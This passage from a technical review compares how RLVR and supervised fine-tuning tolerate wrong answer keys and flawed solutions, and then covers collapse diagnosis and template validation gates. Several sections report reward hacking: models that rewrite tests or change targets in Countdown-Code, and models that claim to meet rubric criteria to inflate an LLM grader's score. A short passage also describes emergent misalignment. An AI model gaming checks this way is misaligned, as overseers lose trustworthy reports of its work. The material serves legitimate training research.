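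In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) saw a larger effect on programming problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B 1.0 to 5.8 passes of SFT and then 400 steps of GRPO. More SFT raised the model's single-attempt success rate before reinforcement learning from 15.1% to 18.7%, but lowered its best pass@10 during reinforcement learning from 80.6% to 48.1%. In one run that started from the model with the most SFT, the single-attempt rate fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At 2%, about 85% of groups of eight programs contain no correct one.

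The peak scores probably exaggerate the damage. In a more thorough evaluation after training, with 128 samples per problem, pass@10 was 0.597 for the model with the least SFT and 0.553 for the one with the most. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B showed no such pattern. Few of its groups were uniform because it already solved 35% to 41% of problems on a single attempt.

### Concentration on one strategy

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report that accuracy fell abruptly late in training with five training recipes, two of which included drift penalties, on both Qwen and Phi models. They attribute this to the loss of alternative strategies, which they define as sets of solutions whose probabilities rise and fall together during training. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training concentrates probability on one strategy and that good accuracy requires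 a minimum number of strategies. If both results hold for a real model, its accuracy must eventually fall.

They also propose a warning index for a group of G rollouts:

MEI = |v₁ + … + v_G|² / (|v₁|² + … + |v_G|²)

Here vᵢ is the direction of change in the model's raw output scores that would make rollout i more likely. The index is 1 if the directions are unrelated and G if they are identical. The researchers set the alarm at 1.013, three standard deviations above normal for models before reinforcement learning. In their GRPO example, the index crossed this threshold early in training and surged again before accuracy fell, so the first crossing is a poor predictor of when accuracy will fall.

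Concentration doesn't always lower accuracy. In a toy task with three correct answers, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO settles on one of them even when all three start equally likely, but the total probability of a correct answer stays high. Rad and colleagues' equations predict the same result. Concentration lowers accuracy only if the model loses a strategy that some problems need. A training method that kept several strategies in use avoided the collapses, but it also added strategy hints to the prompts, so we can't tell which change prevented them.

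### Learning rates and length bonuses

In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics problems at a constant learning rate. Its reward peaked near step 200 and was almost zero by step 280. Gradually lowering the rate to 15% of its maximum avoided the collapse. The study attributes the collapse to updates remaining large late in training, when the advantages had become less reliable. Verma describes a similar pattern, in which training was stable for about 80 steps and then suddenly collapsed, and reports the same fix.

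A lower learning rate can also fix other problems, so its success doesn't identify the cause. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base at a rate of 0.000001, and training collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch between sampler and trainer grew. At a tenth of that rate, the mismatch stayed small and training was stable.

The first visible warning in those runs was a jump in response length around step 100, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Rounding differences can accumulate more in longer responses. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting gradient error that grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the limit ninefold.

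Rewards for short answers can lead to the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a bonus for short correct answers. Some runs also applied a length term, with weight β, to wrong answers. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used 5,553 tokens per answer. The table gives accuracy and average tokens during training.

| Run | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
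|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 87.6%, 2,912 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

The researchers conclude that the length term on wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable. GRPO does make even a small weight β on that term matter, because when every answer in a group is wrong, length may be the only difference between the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β, so a weight of 0.01 produces advantages as large as a weight of 0.10.

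The evidence for their conclusion is weaker than it looks, because one of the two runs without the term also collapsed, and the published formula penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, while their explanation assumes the reverse. A simpler explanation fits all five runs: accuracy held up until answers shrank to roughly 1,800 tokens, then fell. The one stable run was still at 2,255 tokens when training ended, so it may only have been slower to reach that length. In every run that collapsed, length had dropped by nearly half or more before accuracy fell.

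### Models that mark their own answers

Some researchers train without answer keys. The model attempts each problem several times, and the attempts that match the most common answer earn the reward. Accuracy usually improves at first. With longer training, the reward approaches 1 while accuracy falls. This is possible because attempts that all agree earn the full reward even if their answer is wrong. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

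The rewarded answers here change with the model, unlike the fixed majority answers in *Spurious Rewards*, so an early mistake can be rewarded as correct in later steps.

The number of problems matters in an unexpected way. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found training stable with 128 problems or fewer, while runs with 512 or more consistently ended with rising reward and falling accuracy. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model of N problems that have two possible answers each. The preference on problem i is zᵢ = uᵢ + λv, where uᵢ belongs to that problem, v is a tendency shared by all problems, such as a favourite number, and λ is the strength of the sharing. On average, the preference changes at the rate

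dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) × F(zᵢ) + η × λ² × (average of F over all problems)

where η is the learning rate and F is the push that majority voting gives towards a problem's current favourite answer. The first term shrinks as N grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second does not. With more problems, the shared tendency therefore has longer to grow before each problem settles on its own answer. Collapse sets in above a critical number of problems:

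N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

Here δ is the initial size of the shared tendency, and G is smaller for a model that starts out more confident. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the model initially prefers one answer to each problem 62% of the time, which makes G about 0.51. The critical number is then roughly 900 problems when λ is 0.1 and 225 when λ is 0.2.

Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared tendency prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory was less accurate at predicting which runs would fail, because it underestimated how often the network collapsed.

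### Why a slow cause can end abruptly

Training a model on its own outputs can amplify other harmful changes in the same way that it spreads an exploit. If such a change grows in proportion to its current size, the logs can look healthy for most of the run. Suppose a behaviour starts in 0.1% of rollouts and doubles every 20 steps. It reaches 3% by step 100 and 26% by step 160, and at that pace it would reach all rollouts by step 200. Most of the visible damage happens in the last 40 steps, even though no new cause appeared at step 160.

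Ding's experiment demonstrates such a loop most directly, since removing one link stopped it. There is also good evidence for the loop created by an outdated sampler. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separated the sampler mismatch into a part due to rounding and a part due to outdated weights. The rounding part stayed roughly constant. The part due to outdated weights grew, because each biased update widened the gap between the two programs, which made the next update more biased.

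With Qwen3-1.7B, a standard correction that reweights tokens stopped working at step 11. By then the token weights were so uneven that the data carried less than half the information of an equally weighted sample. Loading the latest model weights into the sampler at that point prevented the collapses. These runs lasted only 40 steps, so they are better evidence of how the loop starts than of how a long run ends.

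Deng and colleagues measured the acceleration in their search task and stopped it with a penalty, which makes a loop likely there too. For other causes, the loop is conjecture. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that training moves the weights into regions where small rounding differences have large effects. Aphale and Liu propose that once most groups are uniform, leftover optimizer momentum and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, continue to erode the model's ability, but they did not test this step separately.

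### Finding the cause of a collapse

Wrong labels can produce several of these patterns. An exploited checker can destroy a model quickly, while the wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's experiments led to a slow decline after step 200, so the cause can't be identified from the shape of the curve alone. The following invented log is for a run on 10,000 tasks from 50 equally common templates, with 64 groups of eight rollouts per step.

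| Step | Training reward | Held-out accuracy | Entropy | Tokens | Gradient norm | Uniform groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 41% | 0.41 | 900 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 150 | 0.61 | 58% | 0.35 | 950 | 0.2 | 36% |
| 200 | 0.66 | 61% | 0.38 | 970 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 240 | 0.60 | 54% | 0.75 | 1,000 | 2.1 | 37% |
| 260 | 0.19 | 15% | 2.10 | 1,600 | 35 | 58% |
| 280 | 0.01 | 1% | 3.60 | 2,000 | 60 | 94% |

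Training reward and held-out accuracy fall together, which is evidence against an exploit, since an exploit would keep the training reward high. Entropy and the gradient norm rise from about step 200, before the steep fall. The uniform groups become common only after the fall, so they are a consequence of the collapse. None of this shows whether wrong labels started the collapse. Four tests can help determine that, and the first two need no new training.

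One check is to re-grade a few hundred saved rollouts from each of steps 50, 150, 200 and 240 with a better verifier, such as a larger test suite or a person who solves the task from scratch. If the better verifier reuses the stored answer keys, it will repeat their errors.

- If it disagrees with the original verdicts on a steady 2% of rollouts, a growing exploit is unlikely, though a few faulty templates could still be present.
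- If the false positive rate climbs from 1% to 30%, the model has learned to exploit an error.
- If the false negative rate climbs instead, the model may have switched to a format that the checker rejects. When the same checker also grades the held-out test, both columns can fall while the model's real ability is intact.

**Plotting the reward by template and by source can help find the cause.** With 64 groups per step, each template appears only about once per step, so the plot needs averages over at least 20 steps.

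- If all 50 templates fail between steps 240 and 260, the cause is something they share, such as the checker, the software or the learning rate.
- If one template's training reward climbs to 1 while its re-graded reward falls to 0, that template is faulty. It supplies only 2% of the tasks, though, so its own failure can lower the overall average by no more than 0.02. Before blaming it for the whole collapse, look for damage that spreads to similar templates first.

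**One test is to rerun training on a small audited set.** This means correcting the keys of perhaps 1,000 tasks by hand, then training twice with the same seed and settings, once with the original keys and once with the corrected ones. Both runs should use the same tasks, because an audit that throws out difficult tasks also changes the dataset's difficulty.

- If only the run with the original keys collapses, the labels are the likely cause.
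- If both collapse at about the same point, wrong labels are not necessary for the collapse.
- If the corrected run collapses later, the labels may have contributed. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) points out that a run can also collapse later simply because it learns more slowly, so the comparison should be made at equal training reward as well as at equal steps.
- If neither collapses, the test has failed to reproduce the problem and gives no verdict on the labels.

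The last result is quite likely with a small set. When Zhang and colleagues used a quarter of their data, training still collapsed, but somewhat later. With 2.5%, or about 325 problems, the model was still improving at step 300. A stable rerun on a few hundred clean tasks, without the matching run on the original keys, could therefore lead someone to blame the labels wrongly.

One pair of runs is also weak evidence. Two runs with the same seed soon diverge once some rewards differ. If a setup collapses half the time, as in the experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, one run has a 50% chance of being stable by luck, while five runs in a row have a 3% chance.

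**To test the suspect tasks, you can remove them and resume training from an earlier checkpoint.** In this log, the best starting point is step 150, before entropy and the gradient norm began to rise. By step 240, the model may already be damaged. The resumed run also needs the optimizer's saved state, because resetting it changes the updates. For comparison, a second run can resume from the same checkpoint with the same number of randomly chosen tasks removed.

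- If only the removal of the suspects prevents the collapse, those tasks contributed to it.
- If both runs stay stable, the smaller dataset or the new task order may have been enough.
- If both collapse, the cause lies elsewhere or took hold before step 150. An earlier checkpoint can separate these possibilities.

If the tests rule out wrong labels as the cause, the next step in this example is to compare the probabilities that the sampler and the trainer give to the same saved tokens. The rising entropy and gradient norm would be consistent with a mismatch between the two, and the comparison needs no new training run. If the probabilities differ, rerunning with a sampler that matches the trainer tests whether the mismatch caused the collapse. Lowering the learning rate should come last, because it may stop the collapse without revealing the cause.

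## Why supervised fine-tuning tolerates more wrong solutions

One claim is that a few flawed tasks ruin reinforcement learning but not SFT. The best support for the part about SFT comes from experiments in which models improved after SFT on only wrong solutions.

### Training on wrong solutions alone

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker marked 22,222 of the solutions correct and 25,778 incorrect. They then fine-tuned one copy of each of four models on the correct solutions and another copy on the incorrect ones. On five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct solutions, and improved 94.7% as much.

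Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, found a larger gap. Their teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and it wrote one solution per problem. A 7B student that saw only the incorrect solutions rose from an average of 30.71% to 43.77% on five benchmarks. With only the correct solutions it reached 50.76%, and with all of them 45.57%. (The paper's text has the incorrect-only student beating the one that saw everything, but its own results show the reverse.)

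In *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), training on wrong solutions from a 27B Gemma model worked better than training on correct ones written by people. With 594 GSM8K examples of each, Gemma-2-2B scored 40% after training on the wrong solutions and 29% after training on the human ones. The researchers think the model-written text was easier to learn from because it resembled what the student already produced. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions from the same teacher removes that advantage. In that comparison, correctness mattered a great deal on Countdown, a harder task in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

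| Study and student | Before SFT | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 38.9% | 59.8% | 55.9% | 81% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.7% | 50.8% | 43.8% | 65% |
| Chandra and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B on Countdown | 0% | 36% | 16% | 44% |

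Chandra and colleagues read ten of the Gemma teacher's incorrect solutions and found that six were largely right, with only minor problems. Four of ten solutions with correct answers had fundamentally flawed reasoning.

They also asked the teacher to write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct ones. Gemma-2-2B scored 12% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning. Its best score after fine-tuning was 23% with no flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three-quarters and 8% when all were. Making a quarter of the solutions wrong throughout removed nearly half the improvement, so fine-tuning tolerated them poorly, though the experiment used one small model.

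*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) also reports a steady decline. As the share of corrupted GSM8K solutions rose from zero to 100%, the share of test problems solved at least once in two attempts fell from 43.61% to 13.80%.

### A small error in a long solution

One proposed reason SFT tolerates wrong solutions is that the error takes up little of the text. Yu and colleagues give the example of multiplying 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004, where nearly everything cancels, leaving 502. The wrong solution starts its index at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2, but it uses the right pattern, writes out the factors and cancels them properly.

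The solutions in that dataset averaged 1,337 tokens, so if the slip and the wrong answer take up ten, they are 0.7% of the text. Unlikely tokens contribute more to the loss, but 503/2 is not unlikely once the index starts at 2. The student mostly learns to continue correctly from the previous line.

In RLVR, by contrast, if a wrong answer key rejects a correct 1,337-token solution in a group where some other solutions are accepted, the update pushes down the probability of every token in that solution.

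The mixing experiment gives this explanation some direct support. Gemma-2-2B reached 19% with ordinary wrong solutions, which contain many sound steps, and 8% with solutions that were wrong throughout. The experiment does not show that harm is proportional to the number of wrong tokens.

### Copying the data or maximizing the reward

SFT also tolerates more wrong solutions because its dataset stays the same while the model changes. To compare what SFT and RL aim for, suppose a kind of task can be solved in several ways. Way k makes up a share wₖ of the example solutions, earns an average reward Rₖ, and has probability pₖ under the model.

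- SFT minimizes −Σ wₖ log pₖ, which is lowest when every pₖ equals wₖ.
- RLVR maximizes Σ pₖ Rₖ, which is highest when all the probability is on the way with the highest reward.

SFT tends to reproduce a flaw about as often as it appears in the data. If 1% of the example solutions use a trick, about 1% of the model's outputs should use it too. RLVR can raise that share from 1% to nearly 100% if the trick earns more reward than solving the problem properly.

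But this also means SFT is sometimes the less tolerant method. Suppose the code for the template that asks for the number of integers from 1 to N wrongly leaves out N in 40% of instances, with no pattern the model could detect. After SFT on solutions that match the code, the model should leave out N about 40% of the time. In RLVR, the correct reading earns the reward in 60% of instances and the wrong one in 40%, so training favours the correct reading and can eventually lead the model to use it almost every time. If the code is instead wrong in 60% of instances, SFT gives 60% wrong answers and RLVR approaches 100%.

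When the template's code is always wrong, SFT teaches the mistake, as RL does, because every example of that kind of problem shows the same error. SFT is more tolerant than RL of flaws that are rare in the data but earn a high reward.

Real training stops short of these idealized endpoints, and a model that always picks its most likely token would not show a 40% minority in its output. The reasoning is sound, but the experiments on wrong solutions don't test it because they include no matching RLVR run.

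### The weight of a single example

GRPO can also magnify a rare event. The only rewarded rollout in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, whereas SFT gives every solution a weight of 1. The imbalance grows when many groups have uniform rewards, because rollouts in those groups have zero advantage. If 60 of the 64 groups in a step are uniform, only four contribute to the update. If one of those four has mixed rewards only because the verifier accepted a wrong answer, that error accounts for a quarter of the contributing groups. In an SFT batch of 64 solutions, one wrong solution is about 1/64 of the batch.

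There is little evidence that this magnification explains the damage from wrong keys. Zhu and Kang also tested Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, in runs with 50% wrong keys, and it did no better than GRPO. With either algorithm, AIME accuracy began to fall after step 400, while the run with correct keys kept improving. Dr. GRPO still subtracts the group average, though, so the test covers only part of the mechanism.

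SFT has a magnifier of its own. Compared with a loss that simply maximizes the probability p of each token, the usual loss multiplies the gradient by 1/p:

∇(−log p) = (1/p) × ∇(−p)

A token with a probability of 1% therefore counts 100 times as much as it would under the simpler loss. When Yu and colleagues trained with both losses, training on incorrect solutions gave scores about one point lower than training on correct ones under either loss, averaged over four models. The extra weight on unlikely tokens thus made little difference to how well training tolerated wrong solutions, at least for errors of this kind.

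### Learning a way of working

The best-tested explanation is that SFT on long solutions mostly teaches a model to break a problem into parts, write out the steps and keep going. Yu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on only 444 problems that it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. When each problem had enough different solutions, the model improved about as much as it did from 3,000 random problems. It could learn few new answers from problems it could already solve, so most of the gain must have come from something else.

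The student model Qwen3-4B also improved on the same problems whose wrong solutions it had trained on. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, nearly the 36.4% it reached after training on correct solutions. Memorizing the wrong answers would have lowered its accuracy. In another run, training on incorrect solutions to science questions raised the model's mathematics average from 19.1% to 43.7%, compared with 44.6% for correct solutions.

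A less accurate teacher can also produce a better student. Yuan and colleagues compared their 1.5B teacher with a 32B model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. The larger teacher scored 42.5% on the AMC competition and the smaller one 27.5%, but the smaller teacher's student scored 71.2% on MATH-500, against 67.2% for the larger teacher's student.

This explanation should hold less well when an answer is mostly a fact. *RobustFT* (2024) is consistent with that. It tested noise rates of 30% to 70% on datasets that included multiple-choice knowledge questions, and found that direct SFT on noisy responses substantially lowered performance.

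### Correct answers that teach a bad habit

If SFT teaches a way of working through problems, a solution with a correct answer can still do harm by demonstrating a bad method. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write two sets of solutions to the same 935 problems. The model saw only the problem when writing one set, while for the other it was also given the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set.

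The copy trained on the first set scored 95.1% on MATH-500, almost the same as before training, while the other copy scored 78.9%. On AIME, the gap between them was 27.2 points. The drop took only about 20 updates, in one pass with batches of 48, and no correctness filter could have prevented it.

Solutions written with the answer in view tended to state it early and then justify it. In 47% of them, the answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% in the other set. A model can't use this approach on a problem it hasn't solved yet. The damaged student produced no readable answer on 7.4% of test problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student.

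The experiment also shows that small errors do not always get lost in long text. In the 438 solutions that gave the answer early, the researchers deleted the line where it first appeared, typically 1.4% of the text. The student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, compared with 94.0% for a student trained on answer-blind solutions to the same problems. A few tokens can cause most of the harm if they show the same habit across many solutions. Arithmetic slips vary between solutions, so they are less likely to add up.

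The harm appeared only on tasks that require a derivation. The two students differed by over nine points on two sets of programming problems but did equally well on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

Wrong data can also change behaviour outside the task. Training on narrow material, such as insecure code, can lead a model to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding, finance, health and law, using 6,000 examples per run, of which 10% to 90% were correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply between 10% and 25% correct and then levelled off. Harmful answers became noticeably more common in these three fields once more than 75% of the data was wrong.

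The study is inconsistent about smaller shares of wrong data. According to its abstract, 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically damages performance, but its results section describes the effect as insignificant. It also has no fine-tuning run on fully correct data. The point labeled 100% correct in its charts is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so its results can't separate the harm caused by wrong examples from the harm caused by fine-tuning itself. The side effects at high error rates are a real concern, but the study can't establish a safe threshold.

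### Cheating inherited from example solutions

SFT can also leave a flaw almost invisible until reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown game into a programming task with two files. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other holds the test. The model can edit both, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to something easier, or making the test always pass.

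OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 example solutions and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers followed common practice and kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. The cheating solutions also passed, and made up about 1.2% of the set, or fewer than 200.

After five passes of SFT, the students' cheating rates were still close to zero. The researchers then trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheating rose to 80–90% of rollouts while the true reward collapsed. Gupta and Joshi count these as two collapses among six models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

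Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fairly clearly learned to cheat from the cheating solutions in its SFT data. When the researchers removed those solutions before SFT and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. The model trained on those solutions had also copied a particular method, nearly always rewriting the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target.

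In a further test with three smaller models and 2,000 examples each, cheating began later when 5% of the examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did. In two of the models, it also levelled off at a lower rate with 5%, at about 19% and 40% of rollouts, compared with 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%.

The 1.2% was the share of cheating examples in SFT, whereas the loophole in reinforcement learning was open on every task, so this result doesn't prove that SFT survives 1.2% bad data and RLVR does not. The loophole alone did not make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct collapse, since the model trained normally without the cheating examples. The collapse required both a behaviour that SFT had made available and a reward that favoured it.

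In a second case, the examples contained no outright cheating. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained models to answer science questions, with a language model grading each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. One model first had SFT on answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of its responses for language such as claims to have met the criteria. When the grader rescored the flagged responses under instructions to give no credit for such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

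A model that began with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher guides the student on text the student writes, had 1.7% of its responses flagged. Its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The two starting points differed in more than the flagged phrases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those phrases.

Reinforcement learning can also restore accuracy lost to SFT on corrupted solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, GRPO after SFT brought accuracy back to about 60% at every level of corruption, never more than half a percentage point below the run that started from clean solutions. Training removes corrupted reasoning about GSM8K but spreads test rewriting, probably because the corrupted reasoning produces wrong answers and loses rewards, while rewriting the test earns the reward every time.

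### Why the results are not comparable

None of these studies trains the same model with both SFT and RLVR on the same corrupted tasks. They show that SFT can benefit from wrong solutions and that RLVR can fail on wrong rewards, but these are different kinds of error.

A wrong solution in SFT usually comes from a competent teacher. Most of its text is useful, and the model is trained to produce all of it. In RLVR, a wrong answer key can penalize the model's own correct solutions and reward a wrong one. SFT has no direct equivalent of that penalty, although raising the probability of one solution necessarily lowers the total probability of the others.

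In SFT, the student can also learn skills it lacks from the teacher, and this gain can outweigh the harm from the teacher's mistakes. RLVR works only with what the model already produces. A fairer measure of tolerance is therefore the share of the improvement from clean data that remains when the data is wrong. By that measure, existing results don't clearly show that SFT is more tolerant. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 60.2% on MATH-500 to 70.2% after SFT on incorrect solutions and to 79.0% after SFT on correct ones, so it kept 53% of the improvement. In *Spurious Rewards*, the same model kept 83% of its RLVR improvement when trained with wrong answer keys.

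That comparison is also flawed, because the two studies used different problems and prompts, some of the supposedly wrong answer keys were right, and much of this model's gain under RLVR came from changes in format and style. Adapting to a format could have inflated the SFT result too. But if the rise from 30.71% to 43.77% is evidence that SFT is robust, the similar gains from wrong rewards are evidence that RLVR is too.

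The share of wrong data also differs. Most of the SFT experiments used only wrong solutions, while the claim concerns a small fraction of flawed tasks. Rahman and colleagues found that at such small fractions, RLVR too performed close to its level with clean data in most settings.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would give every method the same starting model, tasks and mistakes. Generated problems would suit this test because their true answers are known. Suppose there are 10,000 tasks from 50 templates. In the first version, 2% of the tasks have wrong answer keys, scattered over all the templates. In the second, the same number of tasks have wrong keys, but they all come from one faulty template. In the third, the keys are correct, but the checker accepts a shortcut, such as an empty answer, on one template. In the fourth, the checker accepts the shortcut on every template.

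Four training methods would separate the proposed reasons:

1. SFT on a stronger model's solutions that pass the flawed checker.
2. SFT on the starting model's own solutions that pass it, collected once.
3. The same, but with new solutions from the current model after every round.
4. GRPO with the flawed checker.

Any difference between the first two would come from the teacher. The second and third differ only in whether the data change with the model, and the fourth adds negative advantages and scaling within groups. The stronger model must not see the stored keys while it writes, because that would add the harm Lee and colleagues measured.

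Each method also needs its own clean run, with a learning rate chosen on clean data, and a run with the flawed tasks removed. The second run shows whether a drop in performance comes from wrong signals or only from having fewer good ones. The true reward should be measured separately for each template, on at least 5,000 new problems, where a score of 75% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Five seeds per setting would be a sensible minimum because identical setups often end differently.

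The claim would hold if GRPO collapsed with 2% of the tasks flawed while the first two methods performed about as well as they do without flawed tasks. Based on the evidence so far, it is more likely that models trained with any of the methods would learn the mistake in a single faulty template, with limited damage elsewhere. A shortcut that works on every task would more likely ruin training under the third and fourth methods, if the starting model ever uses it. If only GRPO failed, the cause would be negative advantages or group scaling, and changing the algorithm might help. If the third method failed too, only a better checker or cleaner starting data would help.

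## Validation gates for answer keys and problem templates

Many faults that harm training take little effort to find before it starts. A validation gate is a check that a task, template or test must pass before a model trains on it. The usual gates range from running the solution code to having people work through a sample, and each misses faults that another would catch.

The pens template shows how a fault can get through. Its code also applies the discount for "more than ten pens" to orders of exactly ten, so one of its 20 instances has a wrong key, which lists the price of ten pens as $18 instead of $20.

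### Running the solution code twice

The simplest gate runs the solution code at least twice on the same parameters and compares the outputs. It catches code that crashes or never finishes, and answers that depend on something random, such as the order in which Python iterates over a set. Each run needs a fresh process, because Python may keep the same order until it restarts.

Comparing two runs often fails to catch occasional variation. If a program prints a different answer in 5% of runs, two runs disagree only 9.5% of the time. Repetition also can't reveal an answer that is consistently wrong. The pens code returns the same wrong answer, $18 for ten pens, every time, so the template passes.

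### A second solver

The next gate compares the keys for sampled instances with answers from a second solver. This solver can be a program that uses a different method, such as trying every possibility where the original code uses a formula, or a language model that sees only the problem text. For ten pens, a solver that reads the text correctly gets $20, which doesn't match the key of $18. A solver adapted from the original code would also get $18, so the faulty template would pass.

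In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this gate for problems about sequences of decisions, such as how much stock to order each month. They changed the numbers in solution code that they trusted and discarded versions that crashed or gave meaningless results. GPT-4o then wrote a problem text to fit each remaining program. GPT-4o also solved each problem from the text alone, and they kept the problem if the answer matched the program's output. They also generated problems by starting with the text, but those problems may be incoherent and have no trusted answer to compare with.

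Agreement between two solvers is good evidence that a key is correct only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong, and the second solver gets the right answer 90% of the time when the key is correct. If it reproduces only 1% of the wrong keys, fewer than 0.1% of the keys that pass are wrong. If it reproduces 80% of them because it misreads the problems in the same way, the error rate falls only from 5% to 4.5%.

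A checker can also share a mistake with the solution code. *REASONING CORE* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) describes an example in Reasoning Gym, the library that generated Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums. In one of its integration templates, the algebra software sometimes fails to solve the integral and returns it unchanged as the key. The checker differentiates the key, recovers the original function and accepts the key, even though the integral was never solved.

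### How many instances to sample

If a fault affects a share e of instances, the chance that n random instances include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of instances are faulty, as in the pens template, a sample of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one faulty instance. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 samples, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. When n samples contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 100 samples the limit is about 3%, because if 3% of instances were wrong, 100 samples would all be correct less than 5% of the time. These figures assume that the second solver detects every faulty instance it checks.

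The pens template has only 20 instances, so checking them all is easier than sampling. When a template has too many to check, the sample should include the smallest and largest values and those around any threshold in the text, rather than only random picks. In the pens template, the values around the threshold are 9, 10 and 11. Real templates also fail at such boundaries. Sileo and colleagues describe a Reasoning Gym template about business days that shows the wrong year only when the interval runs past the end of December.

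**Failures should be counted per template, not across the whole dataset.** Suppose an audit draws 2,950 random instances from 50 equally common templates, of which only the pens template is faulty. It should find about three errors, an overall rate of 0.1% that looks harmless. Grouping the results by template shows that all three errors are among the roughly 59 pens instances and involve orders of ten pens, which helps locate the fault. Correcting one line of code then repairs every instance.

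The total number of samples is the same either way, so the result depends on how the audit groups the failures. Even with 59 samples per template, the audit would miss about one in twenty faults of this size. If all 50 templates had such a fault, the audit would need 135 samples per template to have a 95% chance of catching them all.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TRON*, graded each of 520 programs that generate visual puzzles. They produced 16 instances from each program and measured how often generation succeeded, the image was usable, the question and answer were present, and the checker accepted the stored answer and rejected a fixed wrong one. The lowest of these four pass rates determined the program's grade. Overall, 99.1% of the instances generated successfully. A single failure in 16 was enough to keep a program from the top grade, and only 18 programs fell below it, so all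 of the roughly 77 generation failures came from those 18. In the programs with generation failures, at least a quarter of the instances failed on average. The researchers rewrote all 18.

Sixteen samples are enough to find broken programs but not rare faults. If a fault affects 5% of instances, 16 samples will miss it 44% of the time, and even 16 clean samples show only that the error rate is below about 17%. This audit also treated the stored answers as correct, so it could not have found a wrong key with any number of instances.

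### Text and code that follow different rules

Another gate compares the finished problem text with the code that computes the answer. A program can do part of this by extracting the numbers from the text and checking that the solution code used the same ones. This check would catch the wrong year in the business-day template.

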